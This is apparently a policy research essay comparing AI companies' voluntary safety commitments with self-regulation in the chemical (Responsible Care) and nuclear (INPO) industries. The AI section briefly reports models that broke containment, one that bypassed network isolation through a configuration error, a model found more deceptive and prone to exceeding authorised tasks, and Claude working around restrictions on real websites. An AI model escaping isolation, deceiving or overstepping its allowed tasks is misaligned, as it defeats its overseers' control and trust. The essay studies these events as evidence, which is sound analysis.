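Anthropic had left the safeguards for those higher levels largely undefined, so it could have taken the less honest option of defining them in a way that made compliance easy. Its compliance record would have looked just as good, and the change would have been harder to notice. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the company for giving up on hard commitments but still thinks that dropping them openly showed more integrity than silently breaking them later would have.

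Some scores do change when a company rewrites its commitments. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's marks for defining acceptable risk, and xAI's for outside verification, after the companies changed their texts. Because they were grading documents, a score falls when a company weakens a promise, even if it has never had to keep that promise.

A grader could also hold companies to the Seoul pledge, which they cannot rewrite alone. Anthropic's current policy no longer contains the pause commitment the Seoul text calls for. A strict grader would count that as a failure, while a lenient one would accept it under the clause allowing explained changes. METR's count of published frameworks would not change either way.

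### How OpenAI's halt clause worked in practice

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a situation in which following its rule would be expensive. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

OpenAI introduced stricter controls for Astra, such as isolated testing environments and better protection for the model's weights, and paused only the internal work that did not yet meet them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not formally classified Astra as Critical.

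Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one treats the uncertainty. If a model only appears likely to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards, which it did. If "cannot rule out" counts as having reached the level, the company should have stopped everything until it had specified what a Critical model required. The framework does not make clear which reading is right. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, and it announced in September that Astra had reached the level.

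The restrictions were still costly. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many research projects involving Astra. The company cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with affected work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

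The written commitment probably doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI had begun pausing work immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Those first pauses affected research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, as one would expect after a break-in. The framework probably mattered more in August, since it gave OpenAI a defined level to test for and a reason to announce the result. Without it, the company might have taken the same precautions without disclosing them.

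### Other decisions to delay or restrict a model

| Decision | Reported cost | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, May 2025 | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Delayed general release | No |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and other models, July and August 2026 | "Great cost and delays" | Partly |
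| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, September 2026 | Lost ground to competitors, according to OpenAI | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Missed an October launch | Partly |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations, October 2026 | No figure given | No |

Anthropic's decision to develop better filters for dangerous requests was the one that most clearly followed from a written rule, and also one of the cheapest. Anthropic says it developed them to comply with its policy, and that when it acted, it could not tell for certain whether its models had crossed the threshold. It deserves credit for choosing caution despite this doubt. It also says that it could afford these safeguards on its own but might not be able to afford the next ones.

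Anthropic probably gave up more by restricting Mythos. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model could write working attacks on the software flaws it found, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the company was free to release the model. It may have wanted to prevent harm, to avoid blame for an attack or to keep the government from intervening. Worry about intervention would have been reasonable. When Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards in June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days.

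In another expensive refusal the institute describes, Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of a model and lost the contract. It was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks and does not cover either concern as such.

OpenAI's 11-day stop followed another containment failure. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to bypass its network isolation and gain limited internet access. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must check any evidence that a safeguard is not working and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not specifically require a halt, although the broader duty to contain Critical models during development may have justified one.

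About a week later, on 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

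The 2025 framework required OpenAI to reduce the risk of severe harm from misalignment before releasing a model this capable. But it did not set a pass mark for alignment tests, and it let the company rely on other protections, such as close monitoring or limits on what the model can do. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied a stricter standard than the published one. It also had a commercial reason to, because customers would not want to pay for a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. David Sacks argues that customers already punish unreliable AI, so he would have expected the same decision from a company that had made no commitment.

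Anthropic was also responding to a problem when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, often by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy specifically called for the suspension. It may have made some tests slower or less realistic, but Anthropic did not report that it delayed a product, so the suspension is weaker evidence of commercial sacrifice than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

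These cases refute the strongest form of scepticism, that AI companies never give up time or money for safety unless the law forces them to. They give less support to the idea that written promises make them do so, because OpenAI and Anthropic acted mostly after a break-in or an alarming test result, and often went beyond their published rules or acted where they had none. This fits better with Sacks's claim that companies have their own reasons to be careful. Alex Pascal, who thinks competition drives unsafe decisions, could reply that the companies weakened their general promises in the same period, and that several of them cited competitors as the reason.

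Nobody can calculate from these cases how often companies put safety first, because a company that delays a model for safety has good reason to publicise it, while one that goes ahead when it should have waited is unlikely to say so. Companies are also the main source of information on what they lose by delaying. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI said in late November that it had paused in September despite losing ground to competitors, and it called for shared thresholds so that cautious companies would not suffer commercially. This account is believable, but OpenAI would also have reason to give it if it wanted its rivals to face the same limits.

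The strongest evidence that commitments hold would be a company that kept a written promise to stop, without an accident to prompt it, while a rival released a similar model and took its customers. None of these decisions clearly fits.

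## What self-regulation did in the chemical industry

American chemical manufacturers have run a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, since 1989, and economists have tested its effects several times. In its early years it worked much as the AI pledges do now. Companies set their own targets, graded their own progress and faced no real penalty for falling short. Members' pollution fell considerably, but the studies comparing them with other chemical companies find no sign that membership was the reason, and one finds that membership increased pollution. The evidence on serious accidents is more favourable, though less certain than its headline figure suggests.

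### From Bhopal to Responsible Care

The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and a later leak at the company's pesticide plant in West Virginia, damaged the reputation of every chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

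The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means taking some responsibility for what suppliers and customers do with chemicals.

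The codes told companies which procedures to have, but not what results to achieve. Under the pollution prevention code, for instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but it could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was weak too. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nash adds in *Industry Codes of Practice* that there was at first no deadline for implementing the codes, and that only a hired consultant saw how each company was doing. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency.

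The association applied more pressure over time. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving a board committee the names of companies that had fallen behind. Some of those companies reportedly resigned. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of performance and circulate the ranking among them. From 1994 a company could also invite a team of industry managers and local people, led by a consultant, to review its procedures, and about half the members had done so by July 2000. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company decided who could read the report.

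### The Toxics Release Inventory

Researchers could test Responsible Care because a separate law has, since 1987, required American manufacturers to report each plant's emissions of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. Congress created the register so that communities could find out what nearby plants handle and release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) received reports from 21,669 facilities for 2023, including power stations and mines as well as factories.

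The register suits this purpose unusually well. Both members and non-members of the association had to report, so researchers can compare the two groups. Reporting also began before Responsible Care, so they can see what members were like before they had any codes to follow.

The register also has weaknesses. Companies report their own figures, and the register doesn't record how much each plant produces, so a plant may appear cleaner because it sold less. Adding up pounds of different chemicals would also be misleading, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals according to the size of spill that triggers an emergency response under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

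### Whether members reduced pollution faster

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction. This keeps a plant from looking badly managed merely because it is large and makes a dirty product.

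The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not, as one would expect of companies with a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. This is consistent with the adverse selection that Lenox later described, but King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme after 1990. Most of the difference existed from the start, when the association's existing members adopted the codes together.

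From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler of two models, but not in the stricter one, which compares each company only with itself over time. The stricter model removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but it can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during those years, and few did. King and Lenox therefore describe the evidence that members did worse as weak, but are more confident that members did no better.

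They also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about two among members. The gap remained statistically significant in the stricter model. However, the earlier period covers only 1987 to 1989, a short time for measuring how fast each group was already improving.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up. If so, the programme may have reduced pollution mainly among companies that never joined, and comparing them with members would not reveal that benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies in the early years, which could have made them look dirtier than they were.

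Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought King and Lenox's study had not dealt adequately with selection effects. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they noted that the bias could run in either direction, depending on whether companies joined to get help with cutting pollution or to take credit for cuts they were going to make anyway. They also distrusted some of the data King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in plants' size. Plants are supposed to report the ratio of this year's production to last year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

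The researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. By studying many plants like the one in Louisiana, researchers can separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Economists call an outside influence like the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable.

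This method works only for companies with several plants. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other influences, including whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. These companies had joined for the lobbying and other services, and could not have been attracted by codes that did not exist yet.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Across all the plants, pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress. Membership also raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 per cent.

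The estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise for a reason unrelated to Responsible Care, and the estimate would wrongly attribute that rise to the programme. If Dow instead used what it had learned in New Jersey to cut pollution in Louisiana, the estimate would make the programme look better than it was. Statistical checks found no such problem, but they cannot rule one out.

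The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised air pollution relative to plant size by only 3 to 5 per cent. They could not distinguish this from zero, and the plausible range ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. A comparison that did not adjust for which companies chose to join had put the difference at about 20 per cent, so most of that difference seems to have come from the kind of company that joined. Neither version supports the claim that membership reduced pollution on average, but the finding that membership increased it is less certain.

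King and Lenox argue that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership protects companies from outside pressure, leaving them less reason to make an effort. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found some evidence of this protection. One chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry had set up its self-regulatory institution. When companies suffer less for each other's failures, they also have less reason to press each other to improve.

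Responsible Care covers more than emissions. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized companies in 1995, in which some managers said the programme had changed how they thought and others said it had made little difference beyond paperwork. But all 16 companies had begun auditing the safety practices of the firms that transported their chemicals, and nearly all had involved their employees more in local community relations, changes that the register would not show.

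### The accident study

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied industrial accidents, with a much more favourable result. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again between 1988 and 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

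*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, shows that members' plants had more accidents than other plants. The favourable result comes from estimating how many accidents the same plants would have had if their owners had not joined. The table gives accidents per 100 plants per year. Its second column covers accidents involving leaks, fires, explosions or high pressure, and those in which investigators found breaches of safety rules related to the codes.

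| | All serious accidents | Process-safety and code-related accidents | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Members, estimated by the model | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Members, estimated as if they had not joined | 4.31 | 6.70 | 1.10 |

The 69 per cent figure implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. That is hard to accept, even though members had larger plants and more dangerous processes. The second column is even harder to accept. The model estimates that without the programme there would have been 6.70 process-safety and code-related accidents but only 4.31 serious accidents of all kinds, although the first group is a subset of the second. This can happen because Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each column separately,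 from only 304 accidents in total. The inconsistency suggests that the exact figures deserve little weight.

The main results are also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than most researchers prefer, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants per year. Given the members' actual accident rate, that would be a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. Matching doesn't account for differences that the data don't record, but this smaller estimate is easier to believe. A reduction of that size would still be valuable, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings at $180 million a year.

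If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is that preventing accidents saved companies money. In their slides, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company with fewer accidents faces fewer legal claims and lower insurance costs. It can also do a lot to prevent accidents by having managers watch safety more closely. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the yearly reports and by bringing them together at regional meetings, where leading companies put pressure on the others. Cutting toxic emissions, however, usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process. The law didn't restrict some of the chemicals on the register, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

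Another possible explanation is that the two studies used different methods. The accident study relied on a single instrumental variable, the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of certain hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules were already forcing companies to cut these pollutants, so companies that emitted a lot of them gave up little by joining a programme that promised cleaner air. The method fails if this share also affects accidents in a way the study did not account for, perhaps because plants that handle these chemicals run different processes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reply that the equipment for capturing such pollutants does little to prevent falls or explosions, and that they adjusted for how hazardous each plant was. Both explanations may be partly right.

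### What changed when outside auditors arrived

By 2002 the original codes were losing their purpose because laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a draft of a later study). The association announced a new system under which independent, accredited firms would audit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. The system started in 2005, every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007, and certificates last three years. The association, the American Chemistry Council, counts more than 2,000 audits since 2004 in its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*.

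These audits addressed the complaint that companies were assessing their own performance. If the lack of outside checks had been Responsible Care's main flaw, members' emissions should have begun to fall faster than other companies' after 2005.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions, on average. The study compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. The study also used instrumental variables to deal with selection, and the result held under several different sets of assumptions. The paper's 2013 draft contained hints of an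 improvement in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have taken longer to work than the study could follow.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. It found that certification had no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were. Serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement, but the results give no sign that auditing brought a second large reduction after the one Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reported for the 1990s.

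The scope of the audits probably explains much of this. Auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress towards them, but the company chose the goals. A company with modest goals and excellent records could pass, so even honest audits could have had little effect on emissions. These studies are therefore evidence against one kind of audit, but they don't show what auditors could achieve by checking results against a fixed standard.

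Some chemical companies did want stricter checks. According to Nash, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, adopted its own code in 1991. The association suspended companies that missed the first deadline for self-assessment, ended three memberships in 1995 and later ended nine more when companies refused on-site inspections. Distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the firms they dealt with, and distributors were tired of a different inspection for each supplier. A group of manufacturers later paid for further checks on how distributors handled especially dangerous chemicals, including how they unloaded trucks. Nash thinks codes may work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners, who stand to lose business. At the time, though, nobody had tested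 whether the code made distributors safer.

### How emissions can fall without help from the programme

Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied. The association could truthfully have announced large reductions by its members. An invented example shows why such an announcement would have been little evidence of whether Responsible Care worked.

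If the members of a programme emit 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant in its first year and 850 tonnes five years later, their emissions have fallen by 15 per cent. Measuring the programme's effect also requires knowing what they would have emitted without it.

| What members would have emitted without the programme | What they emitted | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 950 tonnes | 850 tonnes | 100 tonnes less pollution |
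| 850 tonnes | 850 tonnes | None |
| 750 tonnes | 850 tonnes | 100 tonnes more pollution |

In the last row, new laws and better equipment would have cut emissions by 25 per cent, but members relaxed after joining the programme and cut them by only 15 per cent. Emissions were therefore about 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the programme, and its members could still publish the same figure as in the first row.

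Nobody can observe what members of Responsible Care would have done without the programme, so researchers estimate it from similar companies outside it. Similarity matters because members started out with much more pollution, and so probably had more easy reductions available to them. In the data that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used for their draft, pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants in the 1990s and by only 2.6 per cent at other plants, but the members' advantage disappeared when the researchers compared like with like.

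The association's current claims leave out this comparison. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports the following changes among its members since 2017:

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Sulphur oxide emissions intensity | 39% |
| Nitrogen oxide emissions intensity | 15% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | 14% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 6% |
| Energy intensity | 5% |

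Four of the five figures are intensities, which measure emissions or energy use relative to output. If members' output had grown by 20 per cent, a 14 per cent fall in greenhouse gas intensity would have left their total emissions about 3 per cent higher. Only the figure for hazardous air pollutants appears to be a fall in the total, and it is one of the smallest of the five.

The industry as a whole has been getting cleaner too. According to the EPA's *Chemical Manufacturing Waste Management Trend*, releases of chemicals on the register by all American chemical manufacturers fell by 21 per cent between 2014 and 2023, while the sector's value added rose by 27 per cent. Releases relative to value added therefore fell by about 38 per cent. Comparing these figures with the association's does not show that its members did worse, because the years differ, the EPA's total includes the members, and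 about two-thirds of the fall was in releases to land on companies' own sites, which none of the association's five measures covers. But the association has not published the data needed to separate its members' progress from the industry-wide trend.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses has fallen by more than 26 per cent since 2017, and that members are three times safer than the chemical industry overall. The comparison with the industry is better evidence than the trend alone, but the association describes no adjustment for companies' size, products or safety record before joining. A large company with a full-time safety department may have fewer injuries per worker even if it is not a member, so the comparison does not show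 whether the programme reduces injuries.

### How far the chemical record applies to AI

AI companies are also tempted to free ride, and their pledges share the main features that King and Lenox blame, since nobody can expel signatories, who largely set their own targets. An AI company's claim to have become safer since signing has the same weakness as the chemical association's figures, because companies that didn't sign may have improved their safeguards too.

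Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies, while members of the Frontier Model Forum scored well above the other signatories of the White House commitments. These results are hard to compare because King and Lenox measured what came out of chemical plants, whereas Wang and colleagues scored what AI companies had published about their conduct. If someone had scored chemical companies' documents in 1995, Responsible Care members would probably have scored higher too, because every member had to send in a signed report on more than 100 practices and other companies did not.

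All sixteen AI companies had signed the White House commitments, so the scores compare signatories with each other, whereas the chemical studies compared members with nonmembers. King and Lenox also had about 1,500 companies, so they could adjust for differences in size and line of business, which can't be done reliably with sixteen.

There is some reason to expect AI companies to do better than chemical companies did, because free riding is usually worse in large groups and only a few companies develop the most capable models. But the size of those companies gives little reason for optimism, since large, well-known chemical companies were also the most likely to join Responsible Care.

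The contrast between accidents and pollution may be the most useful part of the chemical record for AI. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right about its cause, voluntary programmes work best when carelessness would hurt the company itself and preventing it mainly requires managers to pay attention. An AI model that deletes a customer's files fits this description. A model that helps a stranger build a weapon fits it less well, because most of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. So does a pause in development, which is expensive, like new pollution equipment. This suggests that AI companies would keep their promises about reliability more faithfully than their promises to pause development.

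Testing that prediction would require data like the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI is one of those industries, because no public register records the same facts about how signatories and non-signatories behave, and nobody was collecting such facts before the first companies signed.

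## What self-regulation did in the nuclear power industry

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Their reactors have since become far more reliable, and their workers receive much less radiation. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened supervision at the same time. AI developers meet only some of the conditions that helped INPO. They have no agreed measures of safe operation and no permanent regulator that licenses them.

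### Why the operators founded INPO

In March 1979, the core of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The damage, cleanup and lawsuits cost billions of dollars (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, *Learning by Accident?*, 1996). A presidential commission said the industry should set and police its own standards, and the government should prescribe strict standards too. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. By the end of 1980, every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

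Nuclear operators had a reason to regulate themselves because an accident at one plant threatened them all, hence the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives an example of operators acting on this shared risk. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, the case began to expose damaging facts about both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

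The operators had shared a financial risk even before the accident. A 1975 change to federal law required all of them to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's ordinary insurance covered. This evidently did not persuade them to watch each other. Trout points out that they created no effective self-regulator until a reactor had melted, and according to Rees, officials remembered each utility of that period as an "island unto itself".

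Leadership mattered too. In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, former INPO president Ellis (2015) credits a strong industry leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The fullest public description comes from the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the oil spill commission describes a system that then covered 66 sites, 104 reactors and 26 utilities. INPO inspected each site every two years, as follows:

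1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It watches staff at work and in simulator exercises, and looks for problems that cross departments, such as poor training or a habit of not reporting mistakes.
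3. The inspectors take a week to write their report and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president. They avoid checklists, which might encourage managers merely to tick boxes.
4. The plant replies with a plan for fixing each problem. INPO follows poor performers more closely and arranges help from other plants.
5. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown.

Each year, usually in November, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and tells them every site's grade. The chief executive of a plant graded 4 has to explain the result at the meeting. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants graded 1. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

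Insurance adds a financial penalty for lower grades. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and losses from interrupted production. Its staff may read the grades at INPO's office but not copy them, and it charges plants with top grades less. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but insurance makes it very hard to give up. An operator that left would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None had ever left, and the oil spill commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any that did.

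INPO shows a plant's results only to utility chief executives and site managers. It removes the site's name when it shares lessons with other plants. This secrecy makes it easier for managers to admit problems, but it also means the public cannot judge whether INPO grades too leniently.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects plants itself and can revoke their licences. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. INPO also accredits utilities' training programmes under yearly NRC oversight, and this accreditation satisfies a federal rule. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, adds that three of the five people who decide on each accreditation must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

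The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO needed the NRC. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. The NRC ordered the plant to close in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

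The oil spill commission treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power. The case also supports Lenox's doubts about informal pressure, because the owner resisted pressure from its peers until the regulator closed the plant. Trout, drawing on Rees, reports that INPO got the executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

### What improved

Ellis summarised INPO's results on one slide as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". He had explained nearly the same figures to the oil spill commission in 2010, as World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

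| Measure | 1980s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its maximum possible output that a typical reactor produced in a year | 63% | 91% in 2010; 92% in Ellis's 2015 talk |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 | 0 by 2010 |
| Plant workers' routine exposure to radiation | Starting level | One-sixth of that level by 2010 |

The first figure measures productivity. An increase from 63 to 92 per cent means that the same reactor generates 46 per cent more electricity, which is a large gain for its owner but only indirect evidence of safety. The starting point was also unusually low. David and colleagues note that plants spent more time out of service in the years after the accident, and Claims Journal reported in 2010 that American reactors had run only about 60 per cent of the time in the first of those years.

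The figure for automatic shutdowns is a better indicator of safety. In an automatic shutdown, or "scram", the control rods drop into the core and stop the reactor within seconds. Each scram puts heavy stress on equipment and relies on safety systems that might fail. The figure of zero is probably a median, since an average of zero would mean that no reactor in the country had scrammed all year.

None of the three figures measures serious accidents, because there have been too few to analyze statistically. The United States has not had a reactor meltdown since 1979, but one meltdown is far too few to estimate how often they would have happened without INPO. Researchers therefore have to rely on less serious events.

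### Whether INPO caused the improvement

Economists could test Responsible Care by comparing its members with other chemical companies. They cannot do the same for INPO because every American nuclear operator belonged to it. Foreign reactors are a possible comparison group for the 1980s, because the equivalent international association did not exist until the end of the decade, but their designs and regulators were different.

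In the best study of the early years, David and colleagues followed 47 American plants from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 periods of continuous operation, and estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage. Their model allowed for the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous outage, both of which affect how soon a reactor fails again.

Compared with 1976–79, the risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower, plus or minus about five percentage points, in 1986–91. The average operating time between outages of any kind grew from 26 days to 53.

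David and colleagues give timing as one reason to think that the reforms after Three Mile Island played a large part in the improvement. Plants normally improve as staff gain experience, but the gains slow after about ten years. The plants they studied improved faster as they entered their second decade, when new training programmes and control rooms were coming into use. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and the number of people employed in training grew eightfold.

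The other reason is that the worst plants improved most. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. One would expect this if inspectors concentrated on poor performers. It could also be a statistical illusion, since plants that have had a run of bad luck tend to do better afterwards. David and colleagues reply that luck should also have made the best plants worse, but they did not get worse.

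The study cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. After the accident, the NRC demanded more training and better control rooms, inspected plants more often and, from 1984, required operators to report every event that set off certain safety systems. In the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years. The largest improvement coincided with these closures, which gave the owners of bad plants a strong reason to change regardless of what INPO told them. Peach Bottom's two reactors showed no statistically significant improvement by 1991, although the last period studied began before the plant's management changed.

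Changes in ownership, rather than self-regulation, may explain some of the later gains. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. These companies lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped, whereas regulated utilities could pass much of the cost on to customers. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, attributes a rise in reactor output to deregulation and consolidation, with most of the rise coming from fewer days out of service.

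Safety may have improved as well. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold, before and after the sale, with reactors that their utilities kept, and found that the sales improved safety. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hausman reports fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure among workers, but acknowledges that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

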